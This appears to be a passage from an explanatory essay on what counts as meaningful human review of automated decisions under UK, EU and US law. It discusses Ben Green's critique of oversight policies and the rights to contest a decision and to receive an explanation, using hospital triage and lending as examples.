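The word "meaningful" excludes a reviewer who is there only for show. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, a legal commentary, explains that the reviewer's involvement must be active and genuine, and that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A clerk who may change any label but approves 400 of them in an hour has that authority but is not actively involved. A senior nurse who reads letters carefully, but only after the appointments have gone out, is too late to influence the decision.

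The UK test and the SCHUFA judgment could lead to different results. Suppose a bank employee studies each application properly and has the power to approve it, but follows the credit agency's score in almost all cases. In the UK, this might well count as meaningful involvement. In the EU, the agency's score could itself count as a decision because the bank draws strongly on it. The EU approach protects applicants better when the score has already shaped the reviewer's judgement, but the UK approach gives organisations a clearer reason to invest in proper review.

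Organisations do not yet have settled guidance on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened a consultation on its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 (*Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026). The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe expected final guidance later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow (*AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*).

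### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, and the rules depend on the sector and the state. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some medical decision-support software from its definition of a medical device, and therefore from device regulation. One of the conditions is that the software lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

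A confidence score alone would do little to meet this condition, because a doctor who sees "urgent, 0.80" cannot check the basis for the label. Showing the sentence from the letter that supports the label would help more. The exclusion would not cover a system meant for the hospital's clerks, because they are not health professionals.

The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The 2022 version generally treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the revision, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The doctor's ability to review the basis for the recommendation then matters more, because there are no alternatives to compare. Like Article 14 of the AI Act, the statute concerns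 what the software makes possible, so a product can satisfy it even if doctors never review the basis.

A September 2026 law in California prohibits firing decisions made by AI alone. How much such a rule protects employees depends on what a manager must do for a decision not to count as made by AI alone. If signing the model's recommendation is enough, employees gain very little. An employer that wants to be safe could require managers to record their own reasons, based on facts they have checked, before they see the model's recommendation.

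### Whether a named reviewer makes a decision safe

All these laws assume to some degree that a decision is safer when a person takes part in it. Ben Green challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 policies. He argued that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the results.

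Human review could easily give false reassurance. If the hospital's clerks read every letter but caught only 40% of the wrong labels, the hospital could still truthfully tell patients that a person had checked every decision. It might even use the review to justify buying a less accurate model. None of the laws described here sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a regulator could find that the clerks had training, authority and time without learning how many errors they missed.

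Green's claim is too strong if it means that no reviewer can do the job. In the experiment with radiology residents, the senior residents usually made the right decision even when the AI's estimate was badly wrong, while the junior residents often did not. This variation still supports his practical point, because an organisation cannot assume that its own reviewers can do the job, and a law that only requires a reviewer does not require the organisation to check whether they can.

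He proposes institutional oversight instead of human oversight. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an agency would have to justify and evaluate the system it wants to use, then submit its proposal for democratic review and approval. The hospital's justification could include the catch rate measured with test letters and second reviews. It would then have to prove the 70% that its cost calculation assumes. Democratic approval suits a benefits office better than a private lender, though a regulator could ask a lender for the same evidence.

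### Contestability and responsibility

Another reply to Green is that accuracy is only one purpose of human review. A person who has lost a benefit or a loan may want someone to listen to their side, explain the decision and be able to change it. They may also want to know who is responsible. On this view, review can be worth having even if it does not reduce errors.

The argument is strongest for review after a complaint. The GDPR's safeguards include the right to express a point of view as well as the right to human intervention, so the reviewer may learn something the model never saw. For example, a loan applicant can point out that a debt on the file belongs to someone with the same name. Most experiments on over-reliance gave people and the AI the same case to judge, so they provide little evidence about a reviewer who receives new facts. The argument is weaker for a clerk who checks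 labels in advance and never hears from the patient.

People can contest a decision only if they know there is something to contest. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. *Article 86* gives those significantly affected a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for this right, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If so, it should include whether anyone read the case and, if nobody did, that a high confidence score was the reason.

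Both of these rights cover only the uses in Annex III. If the hospital's system is high-risk solely because it is a medical device, a patient whose urgent letter the model labelled "routine" has neither right. The patient could still use the GDPR to request information about the logic behind a solely automated decision, but would first have to suspect that software had set the appointment date.

The argument from responsibility has a similar limit. A named clerk gives the patient someone to hold to account, but the clerk did not choose the model, the threshold or the number of letters to read in a day. If the file names only the clerk, the hospital and its supplier can blame the clerk for an error that few people would have caught. Green warned about this way of avoiding responsibility. The file should therefore also name the manager who approved the threshold and the catch rate behind it.
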